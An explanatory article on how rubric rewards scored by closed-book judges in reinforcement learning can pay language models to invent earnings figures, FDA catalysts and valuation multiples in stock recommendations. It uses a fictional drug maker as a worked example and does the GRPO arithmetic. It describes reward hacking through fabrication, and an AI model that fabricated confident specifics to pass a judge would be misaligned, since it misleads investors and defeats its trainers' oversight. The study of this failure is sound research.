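# Fabricated catalysts and figures behind confident language-model stock recommendations

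## What a stock recommendation asserts and how rubric training scores it

A stock recommendation is an opinion on whether an investor should buy, hold or sell a company's shares, together with the argument for that opinion, which analysts call the thesis. Analysts at investment banks and research firms write recommendations for clients. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write them too, and a developer can train a model for the task by having a second model grade its answers. The grading model, or judge, uses a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria that an answer either meets or fails. A rubric for stock recommendations may well reward conviction, meaning a clear rating, a target price and specific reasons. If the judge cannot check the reasons, an invented reason can score as high as a real one.

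### The parts of a recommendation

Professional equity reports usually contain a company and industry overview, a recommendation with its thesis, financial projections and an assessment of risks, according to Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, a JPMorganChase comparison of model-written and professional reports. The core fits in a few sentences. Here is one for an invented drug maker, dated March 2026:

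> Tarnholt Pharma is a buy. Earnings per share rose to \$2.40 in fiscal 2025, from \$1.90 the year before. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will decide on the company's migraine drug by 30 June. At 25 times earnings, in line with peers, the shares will be worth \$60 within twelve months, up from \$45 today.

| Part | What would make it true | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rating: buy | Nothing by itself; it has to follow from the other parts | The argument |
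| Reported figures: \$2.40, up from \$1.90 | Tarnholt reported those earnings for those two years | Annual report (10-K) filed with the US securities regulator; quarterly figures are in the 10-Q |
| Catalyst: FDA decision by 30 June | The application is under review and the date is on record | A dated company announcement, often in an event report (8-K) |
| Valuation multiple: 25 times earnings | Comparable companies trade near 25 times the same measure of earnings, and Tarnholt resembles them | A peer comparison with stated assumptions |
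| Target price: \$60 | As arithmetic, 25 × \$2.40; as a forecast, the share price over the next year | A calculator now, the market later |

The parts depend on one another. If Tarnholt really earned \$1.80 a share, the same multiple gives \$45, which is today's price, so the valuation gives no reason to buy. The catalyst is the reason other investors would come to accept the higher price within the year, but it isn't used to calculate that price.

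Dates and labels matter as much as the numbers. Haque and colleagues define a numeric claim as one that a reader can verify or falsify by checking measurable values for a specific entity and time period. "Earnings of \$2.40" without a year does not meet this definition.

### Three fabrications and their neighbours

An invented earnings figure is a number that a recommendation presents as reported, but that no available source gives for that company and period. An imaginary catalyst is a specific event that a recommendation presents as scheduled or pending, but that no available source supports. For example, Tarnholt may have no migraine drug, or it may have one but never have applied for approval. An unjustified multiple is a ratio that a recommendation presents as warranted when nothing available supports the justification.

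A fabricated earnings figure is the easiest to expose, because a checker can compare it with the real one in the company's 10-K. A fabricated catalyst is harder to expose because there is usually no document that rules it out, so the checker has to search for the event, find nothing, and decide whether the search was thorough enough.

No filing contains the correct multiple for Tarnholt. One analyst may defend 25 by comparison with fast-growing drug makers, another may defend 18 by comparison with companies whose patents are about to expire, and both may be reasoning well. "25 times earnings" is therefore hardly true or false on its own, but a reader can demand that the analyst name the peers, say whether the multiple applies to last year's earnings or next year's forecast, and explain why Tarnholt deserves to trade level with those peers. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026),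 a system that generates rubrics for financial research, makes much the same distinction. It uses "reference verification" where sourced facts or a reproducible calculation settle a point, and "judgment verification" where more than one well-supported conclusion would do. For a judgment, its rubric-writing model has to specify the evidence an answer must use, the alternative conclusions it may reach, and the factual errors that disqualify it.

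"In line with peers" is a factual claim, and it is false if comparable companies trade at 15 times earnings and the stock trades higher. But a model can drop the phrase and write that a premium multiple reflects the quality of the franchise. A checker then has no factual claim to contradict, but the multiple is no better supported.

Three other faults resemble fabrication in a finished report, and the most familiar is a forecast that proves wrong. If the FDA postpones its decision, or the shares stand at \$38 a year later, the client has lost money on the recommendation, but it contained no fabrication if the June date was on record in March. Haque and colleagues score ratings and target prices against later market prices, and separately check factual claims against sources.

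A stale figure is one that used to be correct. For example, \$1.90 was Tarnholt's latest annual figure until the company published its fiscal 2025 results. Because new filings and market events change which figures are correct, Lee and colleagues attach an information cutoff to every rubric, the last date whose information an answer may use. A model that still quotes \$1.90 as the latest figure after the results are out has failed to update, but one that labels \$1.90 as fiscal 2025 earnings makes a more serious error, because no source gives that number for that year.

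A recommendation can also make a true claim with a bad citation. For example, it may correctly report earnings of \$2.40 but link to a page that does not contain the number. This fault makes audits harder to interpret. Haque and colleagues' "hallucination rate" covers claims that do not appear in the sources cited for them, so it would include a correct figure attached to the wrong page as well as an invented one.

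### Why professionals mark down hedging

Hedging means declining to commit, or qualifying an answer so heavily that it gives no usable recommendation. Finance professionals have good reasons to dislike it. A client who asks about Tarnholt has money to place and must decide whether or not the evidence is complete. Doing nothing is also a decision, since a client who already owns the shares goes on owning them. The analyst has read the filings and is usually better placed to weigh the evidence. An analyst who writes only that the shares could rise if the drug wins approval and fall if it does not leaves the client with the problem they paid the analyst to solve. In *Can GPT-4 Sway Experts' Investment Decisions?*, Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues (2025) similarly judge generated investment analysis by the decisions its readers make. They found that even GPT-4, now an old model, could influence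 both amateurs and professionals.

There is also an argument from information, and it can be made exact. Let "good" and "bad" be the two possible states of Tarnholt's prospects. By Bayes' rule, the client's odds after reading a text are

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{text})}=\frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}.$$

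If the analyst would have written the same words in either case, the first fraction on the right equals 1 and the odds do not change, so the client has learned nothing from the text they paid for. Nobody can hold the analyst to it afterwards either, because it fits every outcome. Haque and colleagues face a version of this problem when they score recommendations. They exclude HOLD ratings from directional accuracy because a HOLD predicts no direction.

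Some developers write the preference directly into their prompts. *Toward Expert Investment Teams* (2026) describes a trading system built from several cooperating models. The sector specialist's instructions call for a "definitive" one-month recommendation, with a conviction score from 0 to 100 and a thesis.

An analyst can still state uncertainty usefully. One who writes "Buy, with about 60% confidence, and sell if the FDA asks for another trial" takes a position and tells the client what would end the case for it. *High-Stakes Personalization* (2026) proposes similar software for individual investors, which records a conviction statement for each holding, upcoming catalysts, and the conditions that would confirm or break the thesis. Its designers first let a language model generate conviction scores freely. The scores drifted unpredictably, so the designers replaced them with fixed steps,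 each tied to a specific piece of evidence.

The professional case depends on the specifics being real. If a model would write "earnings rose to \$2.40" whether earnings had risen or fallen, then by the same equation the sentence is as uninformative as the hedge. It is also more dangerous, because the client will treat it as evidence.

### What expert criteria look like

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. It is simplest where a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests. A program can't check a stock thesis this way, because next year's price isn't known when the model answers, and a stock can have a bad year even if the argument for it was sound. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* also describes a strong investor's judgment as difficult to articulate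 and teach. A rubric puts part of that judgment into writing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes rubric rewards as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that no program can verify.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied rubrics, which others had used for evaluation, as a training signal on medicine and science questions. A language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The pitfalls were worded positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer earned credit by satisfying them. The design rules also required criteria that a judge could assess without external context or specialist knowledge.

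The fullest public example of expert criteria for finance is *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), which is a set of test questions rather than a training experiment. The researchers recruited 182 professionals in finance and law. The finance contributors needed a master's degree, a CFA charter (the standard analyst qualification) or at least six years' experience. The finance section has 600 tasks and 10,264 criteria, weighted from −10 for critically detrimental content to +10 for critically important content. Other experts reviewed the criteria and accepted 93.9% of them.

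One published finance task asks how a bank can keep its liquidity ratio, its stock of easily sold assets relative to expected cash outflows, above the legal minimum in a crisis. A later turn in the conversation asks which early warnings the bank should set. The criteria include these:

- defines the liquidity ratio by its formula, which the criterion spells out (+10, Financial Accuracy);
- provides at least three numerical early warning triggers (+10, Practical Utility);
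- states at least five key assumptions from a given list (+7, Handling Uncertainty);
- gives a backup option if secured credit lines shrink (+4, Practical Utility).

Practical Utility, which Akyürek and colleagues define as concrete, actionable guidance, accounts for 75 of the task's 124 points, while Financial Accuracy accounts for 10. All seventeen criteria are presence-based, which means an answer meets them by including something. None is absence-based, which would require an answer to avoid something, such as a false claim. The rubric does allow for doubt, since it awards points for stating assumptions. It shows how experts turn "be useful" into items that a judge can check, though this is one task about bank funding and its proportions may not carry over to equity research.

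Akyürek and colleagues require every criterion to be self-contained, meaning it includes all the information needed for scoring. For a stock recommendation, "States that fiscal 2025 earnings were \$2.40 a share" meets this rule and rules out an invented figure. "Supports the thesis with recent earnings figures" also meets it, but almost any figure would pass. The precise version takes more work because someone has to look up the number for each company and keep it current, work that Lee and colleagues try to automate. The difference will matter for catalysts too. Samaya Research's *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark closer to an equity analyst's daily work, includes catalyst monitoring among its tasks and has experts mark each criterion as must-have or informational.

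### From marks to training

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) clearly describe the training loop in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Working on medical and science questions, they find that rubric scores can rise while factual correctness falls, but the procedure is not specific to those subjects.

For each question, the policy (the model under training) writes 16 answers without seeing the rubric. The judge receives the question, an answer and the criteria, and returns a short explanation and a verdict of met or unmet for each criterion. It is a closed-book judge, meaning it gets no reference documents. Financial evaluators also use closed-book judges. For example, the grading prompt in *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark whose queries include requests for stock-trading advice, contains the user's query, the report and one criterion, and requires a "Yes"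 or "No" answer.

The marks then become a single number. For any one question, and in slightly simplified notation, Mahmoud and colleagues give answer $j$ the reward

$$R_j=\frac{1}{W}\left(\sum_{k\in P} w_k\,g_{jk}+\sum_{k\in N}|w_k|\,(1-g_{jk})\right),\qquad W=\sum_{k}|w_k|.$$

Here $j$ numbers the sampled answers to the question and $k$ numbers the criteria in its rubric. Criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$. $P$ is the set of criteria with positive weights, which describe desirable things, and $N$ is the set with negative weights, which describe undesirable things. The judge's mark $g_{jk}$ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion $k$ holds for answer $j$ and 0 if not. The first sum adds points for desirable things present, and the second adds points for undesirable things avoided. $W$ is the total number of points available, so the reward lies between 0 and 1. The answer affects the reward only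 through $g_{jk}$, which is the judge's opinion.

A toy rubric for Tarnholt has three criteria: "gives a clear rating" (+10), "names a dated catalyst" (+7) and "gives no target price" (−8). An answer with a rating and a target price but no catalyst earns 10 points for the rating and 8 for avoiding the fault of omitting a target price. That is 18 of 25 possible points, for a reward of 0.72.

Whether 0.72 is good depends on the other answers to the same question. Mahmoud and colleagues train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, apply it at the investment firm Vanguard, to a model that rewrites search queries rather than one that picks stocks. They state its central quantity,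 the advantage of an answer, as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_{1:G})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{1:G})},$$

where $r_i$ is now the reward of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers to one question, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the toy answer competes with three others that score 0.40, 0.28 and 1.00, the group mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation about 0.28. Its advantage is then about +0.43, and training makes answers like it more likely. The answer that scored 0.28 has an advantage of about −1.14 and becomes less likely. In a stronger group, the same 0.72 could have counted against the answer.

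The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the group mean is the only baseline, so the advantage measures only how an answer compares with the others on the same prompt. When all the answers in a group get the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Bansal and colleagues calculate that with a pass-or-fail reward, if a model succeeds one time in ten and writes eight answers per prompt, about 43% of groups give no signal, nearly always because every answer failed. A weighted rubric makes ties less common by spreading the scores out, which is much of its appeal.

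GRPO also applies the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, regardless of which sentences earned the points. When a recommendation scores above its group's average because its rating is clear and its catalyst has a date, the update also makes its earnings figure more likely, whether that figure came from a 10-K or was made up.

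## When a reward for conviction pays for invention

Under many rubrics, honest answers don't usually score higher than answers with invented earnings figures, at least when the model lacks the facts. Similarly, if a multiple-choice exam gives zero for both a blank and a wrong answer, a student loses nothing by guessing. If honest answers usually scored higher, an update that made an invented figure more likely would do little harm.

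### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the comparison with exams. It defines a grader as binary if every response scores 1 or 0 and every abstention, such as "I don't know", scores 0. The model is uncertain which responses will score 1. Whatever probabilities it assigns, at least one response must have some chance of scoring 1, because the set of plausible responses is finite and the grader accepts at least one of them. That response has an expected score above zero, while an abstention always scores zero. A wrong guess also scores zero, so no guess can score below an abstention.

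Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, is closer to a rubric for stock recommendations, since a language model marks answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A response that does not meaningfully help the user scores 3 or 4, and a fair response with faults such as hallucinations scores 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score below an answer with invented facts.

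Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the choice of scoring can reverse which version of a model looks better. They gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025, then added a filter in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree. For GPT-5, the filter reduced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, but it raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28 when they subtracted a point for each error. A developer comparing the two versions on accuracy would have chosen the unfiltered one, even though it made more errors.

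Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and penalize errors to match. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If the model's answer has probability $q$ of being right, answering beats abstaining when

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q>t.$$

A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 needs 3, and a threshold of 0.9 needs 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle case, but the formula gives 3, as the 2026 paper has it.)

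The formula assumes a grader that recognizes every wrong answer, and a closed-book judge doesn't. Suppose that the judge detects a false claim with probability $p$ and otherwise gives it full credit. The expected score of a guess becomes $1-(1-q)p/(1-t)$, and guessing now pays whenever

$$q>1-\frac{1-t}{p}.$$

With a stated threshold of 0.75 and a judge that detects half of all false claims, guessing raises the expected score at any confidence above 0.5. If the judge detects fewer than a quarter of them, guessing raises the expected score however unlikely the guess is to be true.

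### One rubric, worked through

Unlike a right-or-wrong exam, a stock rubric awards points for each specific detail separately. Suppose a developer scores recommendations on Tarnholt Pharma with the six criteria below, using the reward formula from Mahmoud and colleagues described in the previous section. An answer earns the last criterion's 2 points if the judge finds no unsupported claims in it.

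| Criterion | Weight | Honest hedge | Grounded | Fabricated, undetected | Fabricated, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a clear rating | +3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Names a dated catalyst | +3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Quantifies the valuation | +3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives specific earnings figures | +2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| States risks | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes unsupported claims | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
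| **Points out of 14** | | **3** | **14** | **14** | **12** |
| **Reward** | | **0.21** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **0.86** |

The honest hedge might read: "I can't confirm Tarnholt's latest earnings or whether a drug decision is pending. The main risk is a rejected application." The fabricated answer gives a buy rating, earnings of \$2.40, an FDA decision by 30 June, a target price based on 25 times earnings, and a sentence on risk. Tarnholt actually earned \$1.80 and never applied for approval. If the judge misses the inventions, the fabricated answer scores the same as one whose facts all come from the filings. Even if the judge detects them, it scores four times as high as the hedge.

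A judge who spots a false catalyst would probably not award 3 points for naming one. But if the judge also withholds all the points for the catalyst, the valuation and the earnings figures, the detected fabrication drops to 4 points and still beats the hedge, which has 3, because only the fabricated answer gives a clear rating.

The hedge may also be too weak a comparison. An honest model without the facts could still give a rating, such as "A tentative buy, but I can't verify the earnings or any catalyst." That answer also earns the 3 points for the rating, for a total of 6 out of 14. This is more than the hedge scores, but half the score of the detected fabrication in the table.

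The weights are made up but not extreme. The criterion against unsupported claims carries 14% of the total, compared with 8.6% for absence-based criteria in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed and 22.5% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians. *ICBCBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial research reports, bases 80% of the score on an expert rubric, 10% on whether citations support the text and 10% on the quality of the sources. In *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026), Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues at the software company Intuit trained a model to advise businesses, using ten equally weighted quality criteria. One is whether all stated facts come from the business's records, and others include whether the advice gives a concrete number and a quantified impact.

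Gaps as wide as the one in the table occur with real judges. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a model-written medical rubric under which an unsupported "0.0%" scored 100 and the honest answer scored 36.

### How large a penalty, how good a judge

The obvious repair is a heavier penalty. Let the criterion against unsupported claims have weight $w$ instead of 2, and let $p$ be the probability that the judge detects the fabrication. The positive criteria are worth 12 points, so the total is $12+w$. The hedge earns $1+w$ points for certain, and the fabricated answer earns $12+w(1-p)$ on average. Hedging has the higher expected reward when

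$$\frac{1+w}{12+w}>\frac{12+w(1-p)}{12+w}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad wp>11.$$

The 11 is the number of points the hedge misses by offering no rating, catalyst, valuation or earnings figures. With the original weight of 2, $wp$ cannot exceed 2, so the hedge scores lower than even a fabrication that the judge is certain to detect. A weight of 22 is enough if the judge detects more than half of fabrications. If it detects one in ten, the weight has to exceed 110, about nine times all the positive points together. Akyürek and colleagues use a scale from −10 to 10, on which no single penalty could make the hedge score higher with these positive weights. Several penalties could, for instance one each for false earnings, false catalysts and false comparisons, if their weights, each multiplied by its chance of detection, add up to more than 11.

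This result holds however the developer counts negative criteria. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how research agents revise reports, describes the other common convention, which subtracts points for bad content and divides by the positive weights alone. Under that convention, the hedge scores $1/12$ and the fabricated answer averages $(12-wp)/12$, so the condition is again $wp>11$.

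A harsher rule sets the whole reward to zero when the judge detects an unsupported claim. The fabricated answer then earns 1 with probability $1-p$ and nothing otherwise, while the hedge keeps its 3/14. Hedging wins when

$$1-p<\frac{3}{14}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{11}{14}\approx0.79.$$

Developers do use such rules. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models that answer questions about images, cancels all credit from the positive criteria when a response has a confirmed violation of a "pitfall" criterion. Because its reward counts only positive criteria, the hedge would receive 1/12 and the required detection rate would rise to about 0.92. Ben Shoham and colleagues also set the reward to zero, but for advice that would seriously harm the business, so an invented figure in otherwise harmless advice would not trigger their rule.

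The zeroing rule has the same form as a confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that penalizing errors is equivalent to giving partial credit for abstaining. If abstention earns 75% of the marks, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Here the credit for abstaining is the hedge's 3/14, but the relevant probability is that of getting past the judge, not of being right. If the hedge's reward were raised to 0.75, hedging would earn more than fabricating once the probability of detection exceeded 0.25. However, a model could then collect three-quarters of the maximum without ever recommending anything. Developers have tested this trade-off by training models to abstain.

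### What GRPO does with these scores

Expected reward shows which answer scores highest on average. GRPO, however, trains on the differences in reward within each group of answers, and dividing them by the group's standard deviation partly removes the effect of a penalty's size. In a group of two honest hedges and two fabricated answers, the rewards are 3/14, 3/14, 1 and 1 if the judge detects neither fabrication. The mean is 17/28, every reward lies 11/28 from it, and the standard deviation is also 11/28. The hedges therefore get an advantage of −1 and the fabrications +1.

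| Judge's findings | Each hedge | One fabrication | The other fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects neither | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Detects one, penalty of 2 | −0.99 | +1.19 (undetected) | +0.79 (detected) |
| Detects both, penalty of 2 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Detects one, zero rule | −0.37 | +1.69 (undetected) | −0.94 (detected) |
| Detects both, zero rule | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With the 2-point penalty, two detected fabrications get exactly the same push as two undetected ones. The penalty narrows the gap between the fabrications and the hedges, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion. (As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the advantages also depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Some software divides by one less than the number of answers, which would turn ±1.00 into ±0.87 and leave the signs alone.)

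Under the zero rule, the division somewhat lowers the detection rate needed to favor hedging. If the judge detects each fabrication independently with probability $p$, the average advantage of a hedge in this group turns positive at about $p=0.59$, rather than the 0.79 implied by the expected rewards. The threshold depends on the mix of answers. With one fabrication and three hedges, it is 0.5, because the division preserves only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

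The same arithmetic undermines another repair, checking few answers and penalizing the fabricated ones heavily. Under the condition $wp>11$, a weight of 22 with 60% detection is equivalent to a weight of 132 with 10% detection. But if the judge detects only one answer in a group of 16 fabricated ones, that answer's advantage is $-\sqrt{15}$, or about −3.9, whether the penalty is 5 points or 500. At a detection rate of 2%, only about 28% of all-fabricated groups contain a detected answer, compared with 97% at a rate of 20%.

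An experiment with audits during training supports the same conclusion. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) held the expected fine constant while varying the probability of an audit, using probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.2 with fines of 50, 20 and 5, respectively. The trained model's win rate with a judge rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in audit probability, with an interval of 0.016 to 0.065. The gain was modest, and the audits brought a more trusted reward into training rather than looking up facts in filings. Still, the result suggests that raising the penalty cannot fully make up for a judge that seldom detects invention.

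### When the policy has to invent

The argument so far assumes that the policy lacks the facts or can't easily obtain them, and that the judge rarely detects invented ones. The second assumption often holds for a closed-book judge, because it has no filing to check the answer against.

The first condition is plausible for any policy that works from memory. Kalai and colleagues study facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model can learn only by seeing them. If 20% of such facts appear exactly once in the training text, they expect a model trained only to predict text to invent answers for at least about 20% of all such facts. A small company's earnings per share are similar to birthdays in this way. Thousands of articles repeat Apple's figure, while Tarnholt's might appear in one filing. Results published after the training text ends don't appear in it at all.

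Those plausible errors create the differences in score that reinforcement learning needs. If every answer in a group hedges and scores 3/14, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing. Once a sample contains an invented figure that the judge misses, training makes similar answers more likely. This doesn't require the policy to calculate odds, which matters because models follow stated odds poorly. Kalai and colleagues told their four models that abstaining would receive 75% or 90% of the marks, which is equivalent to deducting 3 or 9 points for an error. All four scored below zero on that penalty scale, so they would have done better never to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, erred towards caution because it gave its own confidence too little weight against the stated threshold.

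### When the policy can read the filings

If the policy has a search tool and Tarnholt's filings, it no longer has to choose between hedging and inventing. It can open the 10-K, find the \$1.80 and write a grounded recommendation that earns 14 points. Hedging is then a poor choice because the policy can support a recommendation with evidence. Retrieval may well reduce invention too, because the policy can copy the real figure.

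A grounded answer earns 14/14, and a fabricated one averages $(14-2p)/14$, where $p$ is the probability that the judge detects the fabrication. The grounded answer therefore scores $p/7$ higher on average. That advantage is zero if the judge never detects fabrications and about 0.007 if it detects one in twenty.

GRPO can magnify even a small difference in score. Suppose that a group has two grounded and two fabricated answers, and the judge detects one fabrication. The detected answer gets an advantage of −1.73 and the other three get +0.58 each, which strongly discourages the detected answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts whose answers score nearly alike. But the undetected fabrication gets the same +0.58 as the grounded answers. If the judge detects only one fabrication in twenty, about 90% of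 such groups contain no detected fabrication, so all four answers tie and the policy learns nothing from them.

Any penalty for looking things up can wipe out a grounded answer's lead. Ben Shoham and colleagues subtract up to 0.2 from the reward for overlong reasoning, after early runs in which reasoning grew until the output broke down. If a grounded answer lost 0.05 for reading a 10-K under a rule like that, the judge would have to detect more than 35% of fabrications before grounding earned the higher reward. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a model of agents that submit reports for audit, deducts separate amounts for producing honest and misleading reports. Its payoffs also imply that the audit has to be more reliable when the deduction for honest reports is larger relative to the deduction for misleading ones.

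Sometimes the filings do not contain what the rubric rewards. Suppose they support the earnings figure and the valuation, but Tarnholt has no dated upcoming event. An honest recommendation leaves the catalyst out and earns 11 points. With an invented FDA date, the answer earns 14 points if the judge misses the invention and 12 if the judge detects it. The invention raises the score even with a perfect judge, because naming a catalyst earns 3 points and an unsupported claim loses 2. More generally, inventing an item worth $v$ points raises the expected score whenever $v>wp$. The penalty applies only once per answer, so a second invention adds no further penalty and only raises the chance of detection.

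*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds a similar problem when a model must report which factors influenced its decision. If auditors check mainly the factors the model reports as important, the model can avoid scrutiny by reporting none. A bonus for each reported factor, like a criterion that rewards naming a catalyst, removes the incentive to stay silent, but it also lets the model gain by exaggerating factors that had no influence.

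The judge can also penalize true figures. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models an audit that catches a cheat with probability $p$ and wrongly flags an honest applicant with probability $\alpha p$, where $\alpha$ is below 1. In the Tarnholt rubric, such false flags reduce the grounded answer's lead from $p/7$ to $(1-\alpha)p/7$. If the judge flags a real \$1.80 as often as an invented \$2.40, $\alpha$ is 1 and the lead disappears. If it flags true but recent figures more often than familiar-sounding false ones, $\alpha$ exceeds 1 and the fabricated answer scores higher. Under the zero rule, false flags can also push a grounded answer below the hedge. With $p=0.8$ and $\alpha=1$, the grounded answer averages 0.20 and the hedge 0.21, so training would favour hedging even when the model has the 10-K in its context.

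The reward has to depend on something that only the grounded answer has if it is to separate that answer from the invented one. A record of the policy's searches is one candidate. *HERALD* (2026) studies a reward for search agents that gives grounding almost the same weight as answer quality, 1.05 against 1.15, and deducts only 0.04 for tool use. The repairs it tests include a penalty of 1.6 for answering without searching and a penalty of 1.0 for citing a nonexistent passage. A program can apply both using the search log and an index of the documents, without a judge. Neither penalty would catch a model that opened Tarnholt's 10-K and then misquoted it.

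## What a judge without the filings can and cannot detect

A closed-book judge would probably miss the misquotation too, because it is given the claim "earnings of \$2.40" but not the 10-K that reports \$1.80. To do better than guess, it would need other information about the company's earnings, and it may have none for a small company's latest results.

### The information limit

Suppose a policy writes the same recommendation, quoting fiscal 2025 earnings of \$2.40 a share for Tarnholt, whether the company earned \$2.40 or \$1.80. The judge receives the same question, answer and rubric in both cases, so its verdict can't depend on which figure is correct, even if it varies from run to run. Better reasoning doesn't help, because the judge still starts from identical text.

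This puts the judge in the same position as the client who reads a hedge. If invented figures look just like real ones, and neither memory nor the rubric helps to distinguish them, the judge can rely only on its prior estimate of how often policies invent things. That estimate can make it stricter or more lenient overall, but it will treat true and false figures alike.

A high detection rate therefore means little by itself. What counts is $p-f$, where $p$ is again the probability that the judge flags an invented figure and $f$ is the probability that it flags a true one. Suppose that the judge can settle a share $k$ of the figures it sees, always correctly, and flags the rest at some rate $u$ whether they are true or not. Then

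$$p=k+(1-k)u,\qquad f=(1-k)u,\qquad p-f=k.$$

Under the six-criterion Tarnholt rubric, a judge that can settle 30% of figures gives the grounded answer a lead of $0.3/7$, or about 0.04, whether $u$ is 0 or 0.9. Telling the judge to be more suspicious raises $u$ but does not change $k$.

If two answers differ only in whether a plausible figure is true, the judge can tell them apart from memory, from a reference figure in the rubric, or from a contradiction within an answer. Less plausible inventions are easier to detect. For example, almost any judge would find earnings of \$240 per share odd for a \$45 stock.

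How much the limit matters depends on the wording of the criterion. A judge can correctly apply "Cites specific earnings figures" by reading the text alone, even if the figures are false. \$2.40 is a specific earnings figure, so "met" is the right verdict. To apply "The earnings figures are correct", the judge needs facts about Tarnholt that it doesn't have. It still has to answer, because a grading prompt like the one in *FinResearchBench II* allows only "Yes" or "No", with no option for "I can't tell". A developer who later sees both criteria marked as met has no way of knowing that the judge guessed on the second.

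### Memory, reference figures and arithmetic

The judge's memory is most reliable for large companies and old results. If a recommendation misstates Apple's fiscal 2023 earnings, the judge has probably seen the correct number many times in training. But the judge and the policy are trained on much the same public text, so a Tarnholt figure too rare for the policy to remember is probably too rare for the judge as well.

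A judge can't recall results published after its training text ends, however large the company. If Tarnholt reports fiscal 2025 results in February 2026 and the judge's training text stops in late 2025, the judge at best remembers \$1.90 for the year before, and both \$2.40 and \$1.80 are believable figures for the next year. Catalysts are even harder to check. A judge might remember that the FDA approved the migraine drug years ago, which would expose the claim of a pending decision. But if it has read little about the company, remembering no application is only weak evidence that the claim is fabricated.

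Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, in effect tested this on stock news. They collected paragraphs about US-listed companies from April to December 2025 and had GPT-4.1 alter them slightly, for instance by changing revenue growth of 8% to 28%. Financial experts reviewed the results, which left 1,826 pairs of original and altered paragraphs. Fourteen models then read single paragraphs, without the original or a search tool, and decided whether each was genuine. All scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. DeepSeek-reasoner scored highest, at 53.6%, and GPT-5.2 scored 45.7%. GPT-4.1 scored 52.7%, and it could not have remembered any of the articles because OpenAI released it before the earliest one appeared.

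Only 703 of the pairs had altered numbers. In the others, GPT-4.1 had changed the direction, tone or stated cause of an event, so these scores don't measure how often a judge detects invented earnings. Showing GPT-4.1 two worked examples raised its score to 58.4%, perhaps because the rewriting left stylistic traces.

Some of the mistakes were the worst kind for training. Models rejected a report projecting a nearly 30% fall in Tesla's earnings and accepted a Reuters-style story about McDonald's earnings with fabricated figures. Jiang and colleagues give these as examples and don't say how common they are. If a judge of stock recommendations made such mistakes often enough, $f$ would exceed $p$.

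The same models did far better when they saw the original and altered paragraphs together. GPT-5.2 then named the type of alteration 96.8% of the time. This task is easier because seeing both versions reveals that something has changed, so the two scores can't be compared directly. Still, the result suggests why reference figures help. With a line such as "States that fiscal 2025 earnings were \$1.80 a share", even a small judge can answer a question about Tarnholt by comparing two numbers.

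A reference figure lets the judge check only the claim that the rubric writer looked up. A policy that gets the \$1.80 right can still invent a profit margin, a competitor's multiple or an FDA date. For catalysts, the writer could list every dated event on record and tell the judge to treat any other as unsupported, but the judge would then penalize an answer for citing a real event that the writer missed.

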